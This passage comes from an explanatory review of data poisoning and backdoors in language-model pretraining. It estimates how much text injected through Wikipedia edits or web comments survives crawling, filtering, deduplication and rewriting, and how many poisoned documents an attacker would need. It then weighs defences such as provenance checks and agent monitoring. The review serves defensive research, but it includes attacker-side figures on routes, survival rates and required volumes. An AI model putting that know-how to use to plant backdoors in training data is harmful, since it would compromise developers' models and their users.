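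They expect that blocked accounts and editing limits would keep a real attacker below that figure. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Later papers convert the estimate into a share of a training corpus. Souly and colleagues describe it as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, although the original estimate was for documents, not tokens. The conversion implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia is 0.067% of documents, so 6.5% of it would be about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. Part of this sixtyfold difference may come from counting tokens in one case and documents in the other, and the two corpora also differ.

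If a simple backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, both percentages matter less. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% is around 400,000, far more than 250. If each edit had a 6.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 into a snapshot. Moderators would probably notice thousands of edits that added gibberish, and the text would still have to pass the developer's filters.

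Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the affected datasets about the problem. Six image datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that let a user reject any file that has changed. For Wikipedia, the team proposed two changes:

- Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a randomly timed malicious edit.
- Holding each snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

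Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the only fixes the team reports as adopted are for the image datasets.

### How much injected text survives crawling and filtering

Graf and colleagues estimated *p* for the comment sections of ordinary pages, a route that covers much more of the web. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts outside text, that this text survives extraction from the page, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

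The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They didn't post anything on real websites. The inserted comments were fluent questions and answers that averaged about 37 words.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
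| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps combined | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters mostly reject pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

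The overall figure of 0.13% covers all pages tried, including the large majority that have no comment section. A comment that an attacker has already posted has a 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, chance of reaching the corpus. The table shows the results of using each rate.

| Poisoned documents needed in the corpus | Comments posted, at 4% | Pages tried, at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 6,300 | about 190,000 |
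| 2,500 | about 63,000 | about 1.9 million |
| 50,000 | about 1.3 million | about 38 million |

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to poison 250 documents, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The lower part of that range may be too optimistic. The 3.4% includes every page where the team detected comments, but in a separate count, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise to more than 800,000.

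The team also notes that websites may block automated posting in ways a saved page doesn't show, and that the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. The results come from a single set of filters, so *p* could be higher or lower for another corpus.

The same method showed that poisoning a corpus through adverts on other people's pages doesn't work. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots from Common Crawl. Browsers load adverts separately, so a crawler that saves only the original page never receives them. The team also found no text written by advertisers when it loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser.

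### Comments and documents are not the same unit

The estimate of 6,300 comments combines results from two attacks. Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document figure using long passages of gibberish, and Graf and colleagues measured the 4% figure using short, fluent comments. Nobody appears to have measured both figures with the same poison.

A comment of 37 words is about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 in a gibberish document. So 250 comments hold about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment. If the number of payload tokens matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need many more comments. They could write longer comments full of random tokens, but the language and quality filters would probably reject more of those pages.

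The training runs by Graf and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they tested a brand preference without a trigger. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the training data for their 1.3-billion-parameter model contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or around 10,000 comments. The model favoured the attacker's brand 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.3 points.

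An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus. The team also tested poison that would be harder to filter out because it had no labels such as "Q:" and "A:". Before instruction tuning, this poison affected models as much as the labelled versions did at a rate of 0.1%, but almost none of its effect remained in the two largest models after tuning.

### What filters have to remove

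If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to remove more than 90% of them when an attacker plants 2,500, and more than 99% when the attacker plants 25,000. The table also includes a stricter target of leaving only 100, the largest number at which the attack failed for every model size in the gibberish experiment. The last column is for the case where the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, which is 14,400 documents at this size.

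| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus | Removal needed to leave fewer than 250 | Removal needed to leave 100 | Removal needed if the share is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.000028% | over 90% | 96% | none |
| 25,000 | 0.00028% | over 99% | 99.6% | over 42% |
| 250,000 | 0.0028% | over 99.9% | 99.96% | over 94% |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, it needs more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, so a filter can stop it by removing a smaller fraction of them. With a fixed count, a filter that removes 99% of the poison protects a large corpus no better than a small one, and an attacker can defeat it by publishing 100 times as much. A filter would need to remove a smaller fraction of the poison to stop harder payloads that need tens of thousands of documents.

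Ordinary quality filters already remove a large share of poisoned pages. The Dolma 3 filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with injected comments. At that rate, about 140 of 2,500 poisoned pages would remain, or about 1,400 of 25,000.

A dedicated filter would also flag clean documents by mistake. At 800 tokens per document, a 15-trillion-token corpus has about 19 billion documents. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, that would be about 19 million clean documents, compared with at most 2,500 poisoned ones in the first row of the table. People couldn't review them all, but the developer could discard everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the corpus.

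The harder problem is finding nearly all the poison, which Hu and colleagues describe as a need for "near-perfect recall". Recall is the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches. A developer can measure it only on poison it already knows about, such as test documents it has planted. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note describing a software change. When the trigger is a normal file path, these documents contain no strange string for a filter to detect.

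Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and others, who made a model learn responses to specific prompts that never appeared in the training corpus. A filter that searches for a trigger next to its payload would miss that attack.

### Deduplication and rewriting

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents from a corpus. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step that compares whole documents, the same number of injected comments survived, because each comment was on a different page and the pages as a whole weren't duplicates.

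Comparing shorter passages might catch more poison. In the brand preference experiments, each model trained on poison built from only 40 question-and-answer pairs. At a rate of 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have seen each pair roughly 250 times, and a developer who searched for repeated paragraphs could remove nearly all of those copies. An attacker could avoid this detection by writing varied text, as Hu and colleagues did. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used had only the trigger in common.

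Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them one paragraph at a time.

| Poison on the page | Pages tested | Poison still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's text after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
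| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better (no trigger) | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed the gibberish almost completely. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents in the corpus before rewriting for 250 to remain. The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but the trigger usually disappeared, which would break the backdoor. Rewriting protects a model only if the developer doesn't also train on the original pages.

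The test didn't include backdoors stated as facts in ordinary prose. These may be more like the brand claims than the gibberish, particularly if the trigger is a plausible file path that a rewriting model is unlikely to delete.

### Checking where text comes from

Another approach is to trust some sources more than others. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is difficult for Common Crawl because no trusted original exists to compare a page with, nobody reviews changes to the pages, and ordinary pages can change completely between crawls. They suggest accepting information only if it appears on many independent sites, which would force an attacker to poison more sites, but they leave the details to future work.

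Preferring well-known sources also has limits. Wikipedia is one of the most trusted sources in pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give it extra weight. If developers do this by repeating its articles, a malicious edit in a snapshot would be repeated too.

Graf and colleagues propose defences aimed at comments:

- removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately from the article
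- giving less weight to pages where anyone can post
- comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk
- asking website owners to require accounts, limit posting speed and moderate repetitive comments.

They didn't measure how well any of these defenses would work. Removing every comment would close the route they studied, but it would also discard useful discussions and wouldn't stop attackers who publish on their own websites.

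The hashes on image datasets provide some evidence of how much clean data source checks would reject. When Carlini and colleagues rechecked in 2023 a dataset first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, although most had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Web pages change often too, so exact matching would probably reject many clean ones.

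### Testing the trained model

Ordinary tests of a finished model don't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they were about as good as the clean model at writing shell commands.

The same experiments suggest one weak signal of poisoning. On prompts that resembled the attack but lacked the trigger, poisoned models ran the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would also have to choose similar prompts without knowing the attack. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the command never appeared.

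Souly and colleagues review methods for finding or removing backdoors. A developer can search inputs for unusual strings, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, or train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They note that searching for unusual strings can produce false alarms, because real text is full of them, and that fine-tuning on clean examples can fail to remove backdoors from large models. In their own experiments on smaller models, further clean training weakened the backdoors, sometimes almost to nothing.

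Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the attack succeeds only if the agent runs a particular command, so a developer can isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures, which the team proposed but didn't evaluate, don't depend on how many poisoned documents were in the corpus. They wouldn't stop a backdoor whose payload is text, such as a false statement.

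### Whether defenders have the advantage

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect the corpus and the trained model. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into a corpus, so knowing that 250 documents are enough helps them less than it helps defenders.

A developer who keeps the corpus benefits from acting after the attacker, because filters invented later can still search the old data. Finding a single poisoned document could also expose the trigger. A plain text search for the trigger would then find the rest, at least if it is a rare string, achieving recall that a general filter can't.

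A developer has to find the poisoned documents to remove them, and if their number is fixed, a random sample of a given size is less likely to include one as the corpus grows. With 250 poisoned documents among 19 billion, a sample of 10,000 has about a 0.013% chance of including one. Inspecting the model is also difficult without knowing the trigger.

The attacker can also study the defence before publishing anything, because some developers release their filtering tools. Graf and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a language model revise injected comments over several rounds, using feedback from the Dolma 3 filters. The revisions didn't significantly improve the comments' survival, possibly because the filters evaluate the whole page, most of which the attacker can't change. This result is good evidence for the defender, although it covers only one set of filters and one way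 of revising the text.

If the 4% survival estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's argument about access is weaker for an attacker who can post thousands of comments. It remains strong for the gibberish attack, because filters and rewriting would probably remove most of that text.

A developer who finds poison before training only has to delete it, but Graf and colleagues point out that one who finds it afterwards may have to retrain the model from scratch.
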